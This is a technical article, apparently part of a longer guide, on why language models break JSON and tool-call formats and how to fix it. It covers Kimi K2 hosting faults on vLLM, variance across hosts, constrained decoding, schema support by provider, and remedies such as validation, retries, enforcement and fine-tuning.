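The best-documented hosting failure involves Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot built to use tools. To call a tool, such as a web search, the model writes the tool's name and a JSON object with its inputs. The object has to match a schema, so tool calls test whether the model follows an output format.

Moonshot has a set of 4,000 test requests for checking hosts. A developer ran it on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, and described the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

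| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Calls with schema errors | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid share of calls | 100% | 88% | 76% |

At first, vLLM produced 17% as many valid calls as Moonshot's service. The developer found three faults, none of them in the weights.

The most damaging fault involved the chat template. Kimi's template can end the prompt with a marker for the start of the model's turn, but the serving program has to turn this option on. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function lists by name, and Kimi's function didn't list this one. vLLM dropped it without an error message, so the prompt ended with the user's message and the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. The developer found the fault by building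 the prompts separately and sending them to a lower-level interface, which removed most of the failures. Moonshot then added the option to the list.

Another fault occurred when an earlier message had no text. vLLM replaced the empty string with a list containing an empty piece of text. The template was written to handle only strings, so it pasted the code for the list into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both strings and lists.

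The last fault was in the parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's reply. It required identifiers like `functions.search:2`. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead, especially when earlier messages contained identifiers in that form, and the parser then discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model. Fixing the prompts made the short identifiers less common, and the developer also proposed a more tolerant parser.

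After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold. (The article's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors, slightly different from its table.) But the valid share of calls fell, because the model attempted over a thousand more calls. Someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that the repairs made things worse.

Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM lacked for this purpose. The perfect score therefore reflects both the model and the constrained decoding, and the 76% may be closer to what the model does unaided.

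### How much hosts differ

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports results for other hosts. Its tests of November 15, 2025 covered 16 services and programs running the September version of Kimi K2, including two of Moonshot's own. The share of tool calls that matched the schema was at least 96.7% for nine of them, 84.5% for one, and between 72% and 76% for the other six. For a newer model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the range was 83% to 100%.

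So a single model can produce two clusters of compliance rates, depending on who runs it. One plausible reason is that only hosts in the upper cluster used constrained decoding. The lower cluster includes vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, and Moonshot advises hosts to add constrained decoding. But Moonshot doesn't report which hosts had it, and says some may have used outdated versions of the model.

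The verifier also measures whether a host calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service. If both call a tool on $B$ requests, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{\text{host's calls} + \text{Moonshot's calls}}$$

The first vLLM run made only 248 calls, so it could have scored at most $2 \times 248/(248 + 1{,}286)$, or 32%. Moonshot's own service averaged 84% against itself, and Moonshot considers anything above 80% acceptable for this model. All 1,042 calls from the host Groq were valid, but its score was 69.5%, so it often called tools on different requests than Moonshot's service did.

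Moonshot has an interest in the results because it sells access to Kimi K2 and uses its own service as the standard. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lets others repeat the check for K2 Thinking using half of the requests.

The later Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, covers more than tool calls. It first checks that a host enforces the required settings, because Moonshot traced many reports of odd scores to incorrect settings. It then tests text recognition in images, visual reasoning, long mathematics answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose memory bugs and damage from reduced numerical precision that short tests miss.

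Other models also vary by host. He and colleagues sent the same mathematics problems to 11 hosts of Llama 3.3 70B and measured accuracy from 40% to 75%. On an information-extraction task, accuracy across five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 80% to 93%. These small tests measured accuracy rather than format, and He and colleagues don't try to identify the causes of the variation.

Hosts often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, but La Rosa's results suggest that this reduced precision usually isn't enough by itself to explain the gap. Going from about eight bits per weight to three changed accuracy at temperature 0 by at most 5 points for models with 7 billion or more parameters. He and colleagues also found that hosts advertising the same precision could differ sharply.

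The serving software can also change results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that switching serving software could shift benchmark scores enough to change how models rank, because of hidden defaults and small rounding differences that build up. At temperature 0, a rounding difference could change whether a response starts with a brace or a code fence if the model gives the two nearly equal probability.

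### What this means for tests run through a router

Alhumud et al. and Young et al. both accessed their models through OpenRouter, which can send requests for one model to any of several hosts. *Forty Questions* (2026) examined 104 combinations of host and model on OpenRouter, covering 14 open models. The hosts' stated precision ranged from 16 bits down to 4, and some hosts stated none. A study that doesn't record which hosts served its models may therefore compare one model at 16 bits with another at 4, and either model may also be served with a faulty template.

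Hosts also report errors inconsistently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that some hosts sent the status code for success with an empty reply or a JSON object describing an error. A careless test could count the empty reply as a format failure and the error object as valid JSON. Ten models passed none of Young and colleagues' tests, and miscounted errors might explain some of those results, though nobody has checked.

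Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by pinning each model to one host. On OpenRouter, this takes one extra request field, `{"provider": {"only": ["HOST_NAME"]}}`. Checking several hosts can also be cheap. *Forty Questions* used one-word answers to compare each host with others running the same model, and its 36,918 calls cost $7.20 in total.

### Could hosting explain the published gaps?

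Hosting faults can produce gaps as large as the published ones. A missing marker like the one in the Kimi K2 case could harm any chat request, including a short question about Arabic numbers. But nobody has shown that such faults caused the split in *ArabicNumBench* or the failures in Young and colleagues' test.

There is also good evidence that large gaps can occur without a hosting fault. La Rosa ran every model on the same software with prompts built from the official templates, and at temperature 0.7 the rates for the closing sentence on mathematics still ranged from 15% to 99%. Another example is the difference in code fences between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic.

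Hosting seems more likely to explain individual surprising scores than the whole pattern. To explain the whole pattern, each of the 44 low-scoring models in *ArabicNumBench* would need a hosting fault that the high scorers didn't have. To check, researchers could rerun several low scorers on two or three pinned hosts each. If a model's rate stays low on all of them, its host probably isn't the cause.

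### What to log

A test can be checked later only if its records show what each model received and returned. For every request, save:

- **Host:** the company that answered, its stated precision, and the serving software and version if known.
- **Model version:** the exact version or file, plus the date, since a host can change what it serves under the same name.
- **Template:** its version and, for open models, the full text after the template has been applied. Llama's template inserts the current date, so even an unchanged request can produce a different prompt the next day.
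- **Parameters:** temperature, the rule for discarding tokens, the token limit, the reasoning setting and any format enforcement. Record which settings the service rejected or filled in by default.
- **Stop reason:** whether the model finished, called a tool or hit the limit, with separate counts of reasoning and visible tokens where available.
- **Raw reply:** the complete response, including the status code, before any program removes fences or extracts an answer.

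The stop reason and raw reply are most useful together. Llama 3.1 hit La Rosa's token limit at temperatures of both 0.7 and 1.3, but the sampled replies at 0.7 were sensible reasoning that was cut short, while those at 1.3 were nonsense. A higher limit would help only at 0.7.

Some of this information isn't available for closed models. According to an article republished by O'Reilly, Anthropic has never provided token probabilities, OpenAI doesn't provide them for its GPT-5 models, and all the major companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning. A researcher can read the probabilities of an opening brace and a code fence directly from an open model, but with most closed models can only estimate them by repeating the request many times at a temperature above 0.

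## Getting valid output from models that do not comply

A developer can often get usable data from a model without knowing why it breaks the format. The table lists the remedies in the order I expect most people to try them, starting with the cheapest and easiest to undo.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the object and validate it | Code fences, introductions | A few lines of code |
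| Retry with a precise error | Faults the model can correct once it knows about them | Extra calls with longer prompts |
| Enforce the schema | Missing fields, wrong types, illegal labels | Rejected schemas, sometimes less accurate content |
| Reformat in a second call | Prose replies, reasoning that suffers from the format | About twice the tokens |
| Fine-tune | A persistent fault in one high-volume task | Training data and upkeep |
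| Change model | Faults that survive everything else | Price and retesting |

### Extract, validate and retry

This Python function covers the first two remedies:

~~~python
import json

def get_valid(ask, prompt, check, tries=3):
    message = prompt
    for _ in range(tries):
        reply = ask(message)
        try:
            start = reply.index("{")
            obj, end = json.JSONDecoder().raw_decode(reply, start)
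            faults = check(obj)
        except ValueError as error:
            faults = [f"No readable JSON object: {error}"]
        if not faults:
            return obj
        message = (prompt + "\n\nYour last reply:\n" + reply
                   + "\n\nCorrect these faults:\n" + "\n".join(faults))
    return None
~~~

Here `ask` sends a message to the model, and `check` lists any broken schema rules, as before. A fault message like "summary has 54 characters, limit 40" is more useful than "invalid reply" because it identifies what to change. If all three attempts fail, the function returns nothing, and the pipeline can pass the item to a person or another model.

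Extraction comes first because the error message may otherwise report only the fence and omit a second fault. It can also make many retries unnecessary, as it would have for more than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts in Verma's test.

The main risk is that the function takes the first object it finds, so if a model writes a draft and then a corrected version, the pipeline gets the draft.

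### How enforcement works

Constrained decoding prevents structural faults while the model is writing. It has four steps:

1. The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted reply.
2. Before each new token, it works out which tokens the grammar permits next, given the text so far.
3. It masks all the others, which sets their probability to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% and draws a token as usual. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the object is complete.

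A simplified grammar for the watch schema, with fixed spacing and field order, looks like this:

~~~text
reply  = '{"product": ' string ', "sentiment": ' label ', "summary": ' string '}'
label  = '"positive"' | '"negative"' | '"mixed"'
string = '"' any number of characters '"'
~~~

If $P(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $m(t)$ is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest, the new probability is

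$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)\,m(t)}{\sum_u P(u)\,m(u)}$$

Suppose the model has just written `"sentiment": "` and is considering four tokens.

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 50% | no | 0% |
| mixed | 25% | yes | 50% |
| positive | 15% | yes | 30% |
| negative | 10% | yes | 20% |

The permitted tokens together had 50% of the probability, so each one's probability doubles. The reply will have a valid label, but not necessarily a correct one. The model's first choice was "neutral", which suggests that the schema is missing a needed label. Validation would have exposed that problem if the format had only been requested in the prompt, but enforcement hides it.

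### Engines differ in the schemas they can enforce

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines, the programs that do this masking, on schemas from real software. Four were open-source engines run with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and the other two were OpenAI's and Google's services. The table shows the share of schemas that led to a valid object.

| Schemas | Prompt only | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
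|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 75% | 79% | 59% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 57% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 39% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

OpenAI's low figures come almost entirely from rejected schemas. Its service accepted only 30% of the GitHub schemas with 10–30 fields, but 97% of its replies to the accepted schemas were valid. Google's service accepted 8%. These figures are for schemas as people originally wrote them, but a developer can often rewrite one to fit a provider's rules.

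Outlines did worse than no enforcement on all three GitHub collections, mainly because it timed out. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and another 40 to generate the reply, but common features such as `enum` could take Outlines between 40 seconds and 10 minutes.

An engine can also accept a schema and then ignore part of it. The official tests for JSON Schema cover 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in three categories but let through invalid data in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and let through invalid data in one. An engine that rejects few schemas may therefore still enforce them poorly, so a pipeline should validate replies even when enforcement is on.

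Guidance performed best overall, but Geng and colleagues published the benchmark through the Guidance project's GitHub account, so they may have an interest in that result.

Enforcing a format can make generation faster or slower, depending on the tool. The model took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token with Guidance and 30 to 47 with Outlines, compared with 15 to 17 without enforcement. Guidance saves time by filling in text that the grammar fully determines, such as field names, without running the model.

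### What one provider supports

Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, supports only part of JSON Schema. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* gives these rules:

| Schema feature | Support on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Basic types, `enum`, `const`, `anyOf` | yes |
| `pattern` | yes, except lookaround and backreferences |
| `minItems` | only the values 0 and 1 |
| `minLength`, `maxLength`, `minimum`, `maximum` | no |
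| Schemas that refer to themselves | no |
| `additionalProperties` | must be `false` on every object |
| Optional fields | at most 12 in the whole schema |
| Fields that allow several types | at most 16 |

Bedrock would reject the watch schema because it uses `maxLength` and doesn't set `additionalProperties`. The developer would have to add `"additionalProperties": false`, remove the length limit, and check the summary's length afterwards.

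Bedrock can take about 90 seconds to compile a new schema, and it then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours. That delay hardly matters for a pipeline with one schema, but it would be a serious problem for a pipeline that builds a new schema for every request.

Providers support different subsets of JSON Schema. *SO-Bench*, which tests how well models extract data from images into JSON, has about 1,800 samples, but only about 1,200 had schemas that both OpenAI and Google supported. Providers can change their rules, so it's worth testing the real schema on each service before choosing one.

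### Counting the rejected schemas

Measured compliance under enforcement depends heavily on how a study counts rejected schemas. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) collected schemas that people had used to extract data from web pages. They sent 2,761 requests each to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the providers' schema modes. When a service refused a request, they resent it in plain JSON mode.

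The same Claude run can give four very different results:

| What counts | Claude's compliance |
|---|---|
| Only requests that the schema mode accepted | 99.9% |
| All completed requests, including those resent in JSON mode | 98.3% |
| The same, with rejected schemas as failures | 89.9% |
| The same, with every resent request as a failure | 38.2% |

The 38.2% is misleading because a rate limit, not the schemas, caused 1,459 of the 1,704 refusals. Anthropic's service allowed 20 new grammars per minute, and the researchers sent 16 requests at a time. Brach and colleagues had earlier reported a schema rejection rate of 62%, which they corrected.

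The other 245 requests were real rejections. Schema size or compilation limits caused 132, unsupported uses of `additionalProperties` caused 89, other unsupported keywords caused 14, and the users' own faulty schemas caused 10. Among requests that got past the rate limit, the service rejected 4.5% of the simplest schemas and 91% of the most complex.

The service rejected 29 of the 32 most complex schemas, but Claude's replies were valid for all 32 once the rejected ones went through plain JSON mode. A developer whose schema fails to compile can therefore put it in the prompt, use JSON mode and validate the result.

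GPT-5.6 had almost the opposite pattern. OpenAI's service rejected only two schemas as invalid, but the model's compliance fell to 84.4% on the most complex schemas. The researchers had set the `strict` option to false, so the service probably didn't fully enforce the schemas. For the same reason, these results don't show that OpenAI has fixed the low coverage that Geng and colleagues found in 2025.

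Enforcement hasn't closed the gap, but some of it now appears as rejected schemas instead of invalid replies. One provider may reject a difficult schema, while another accepts it and sometimes returns an invalid reply. A comparison that leaves out the rejections makes the stricter provider look nearly perfect.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

This dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions made models reason less accurately. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now long out of date. On one puzzle, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies in JSON mode gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as or better than free text.

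Will Kurt argued in a reply that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts on three of the same tasks, with a reasoning field before the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.1% of the school mathematics problems without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it. Enforcement didn't lower accuracy on the other two tasks either.

That result addresses only part of the original claim. The prompts seem to have asked for JSON in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the format but not of requesting it.

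*The Format Tax* separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. Six open models averaged 61.5% on reasoning tasks when they could answer freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Correct answers counted in any format. The request lowered the average by 4.2 points and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6, so the request accounted for nearly three quarters of the loss.

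Newer closed models mostly avoided this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a required format than without one. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when OpenAI's service enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It gained about two points with enforced JSON. The study suggests that the model's training covered enforced JSON but not other formats.

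### When a prompt beats enforcement

Enforcement isn't always the best choice even for JSON. *SO-Bench* compared the providers' schema modes with ordinary prompts that included the schema.

| Model | Valid, prompt only | Valid, enforced | Fields correct, prompt only | Fields correct, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.2% | 99.8% | 56.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
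| GPT-5 mini | 99.9% | 94.5% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.0% | 95.4% | 71.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 96.9% | 76.2% | 71.8% |

Enforcement made the two older models' replies valid more often, but all six models got more fields right with a prompt alone. Some enforced replies were still invalid, which is odd, and the study doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that the replies were cut off. Enforcement can improve validity very little for a model that already follows the schema over 99% of the time.

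Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, found a similar trade-off in 22 open models. Each model turned 995 office emails into JSON under five set-ups, three of which appear below. The counts are totals across all the models, which together gave about 22,000 replies per set-up.

| | Schema in prompt only | Enforced only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed replies | 1,597 | 135 | 18 |
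| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,242 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 28,903 | 20,652 |
| Completely correct replies | 7,791 | 6,129 | 7,646 |

Adding enforcement to the prompt nearly eliminated failed replies but slightly lowered the number of completely correct ones. Some of the extra wrong values must come from replies that previously failed and so had no values to check. But that can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 14B's correct replies fell from 433 to 364.

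The weakest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave at most 205 completely correct replies with the prompt alone and 390 with enforcement. Enforcement seems most useful for models that can find the right information but often break the structure.

The middle column also shows why the schema should stay in the prompt when enforcement is on. Without the schema in the prompt, the models had to infer what each field meant while the software blocked any output that did not fit the schema.

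Enforcement can also keep a reply from finishing. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* tried it in vLLM, and the model sometimes wrote newlines until it reached the token limit. The grammar permitted this because JSON allows whitespace between its parts. The team went back to requesting the format only in the prompt. An engine that limits whitespace would have prevented the problem.

### Reformat in a second call

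If a format makes a model reason worse, the model can answer freely first and put the answer into the format in a second call. In *The Format Tax*, this improved accuracy significantly over a single formatted call in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it significantly in two. Turning on the model's reasoning mode improved accuracy significantly in 43 comparisons and lowered it significantly in 11. Both methods let the model work out its answer before formatting it.

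The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, adds a delay, and can itself fail. When Qwen3-8B had to put its answers to logic puzzles into LaTeX, its score with one version of the prompt fell by 31 points in a single call and by 36 in two. *BoN Appetit* reports that a separate model sometimes rephrased or shortened the reasoning it was supposed to reformat.

A pipeline can save money by making the second call only when the first reply doesn't parse. Tam and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Haiku and improved the scores for JSON and YAML. The second call repairs broken syntax, but it can't restore accuracy that the model lost while writing the first reply.

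### Fine-tune or change the model

Fine-tuning makes sense when one task has enough volume to justify the work. Brach and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 25,000 web extraction examples. Its schema compliance rose from 79.5% to 91.7%, close to the 93.6% of a 30-billion-parameter model in the same family. The test data overlapped with the training data, but on 100 separate examples, compliance was still 90.0%.

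The content was less reliable. GPT-5-nano had written the training answers, and when the researchers checked its drafts for the 100 separate examples, they changed 31.7% of the values. A model trained on another model's replies may learn that model's mistakes, so the values need checking as well as the format.

Fine-tuning on correct examples seems better to try first than reinforcement learning. *SO-Bench* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 14,000 examples with each method. Schema compliance rose from 58.7% to 81.3% with fine-tuning and to 72.0% with reinforcement learning.

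Switching to a different model takes less work than training one and may help more. GPT-5.6 complied 98.8% of the time on Brach and colleagues' test, compared with 91.9% for their trained model in the same run. But a larger model may cost more per call, and a company with private data may not be able to send it to an outside service. The developer also has to test the prompt again, because wording that works with one model can fail with another.

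### Choosing a remedy for one pipeline

Suppose a shop has 10,000 watch reviews to process with the invented model from earlier, which opens 30% of its replies with a brace. Suppose also that 90% of the model's objects satisfy the schema, whether or not the reply opens with a brace, and the other 10% have a summary that is too long.

If each attempt is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts per valid reply is

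$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

The last two rows of the table assume that reformatting gives a valid reply 98% of the time and that a stronger model gives one 99% of the time at five times the price.

| Approach | Valid per attempt | Calls per valid reply | Cost per valid reply, in calls to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require bare JSON and retry | 27% | 3.70 | 3.70 |
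| Extract, validate and retry | 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Enforce all but the length limit, validate and retry | 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Reformat every reply in a second call | 98% | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Use the stronger model | 99% | 1.01 | 5.05 |

The shop should choose extraction. Enforcement costs the same but gains nothing, because many services can't enforce the one rule the model still breaks. If the model often left out fields or invented labels, enforcement would be the better choice.

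The formula can be badly wrong if a model repeats the same formatting error. At temperature 0, this model always opens with a code fence, so under a rule that requires bare JSON, $p$ is zero and retrying the same prompt will not help.

A good average can hide the same problem. Suppose the over-long summaries all come from the same 1,000 reviews, for which the model never stays under the limit. The average is still 90%, but the results are very different:

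| With at most three attempts per review | Calls | Reviews without a valid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 11,100 | 10 |
| The same 1,000 reviews always fail | 12,000 | 1,000 |

A retry therefore has to change something, for example by adding an error message. The success rate can then differ sharply between attempts, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Verma's test. Haiku averaged 2.9 calls per valid reply.

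Before processing all 10,000 reviews, the shop could run a few hundred and measure how often a retry produces a valid summary after the first attempt fails. If retries rarely work, the shop should find another way to shorten the summaries, such as a clearer prompt or a different model, or raise the 40-character limit if the application has room.
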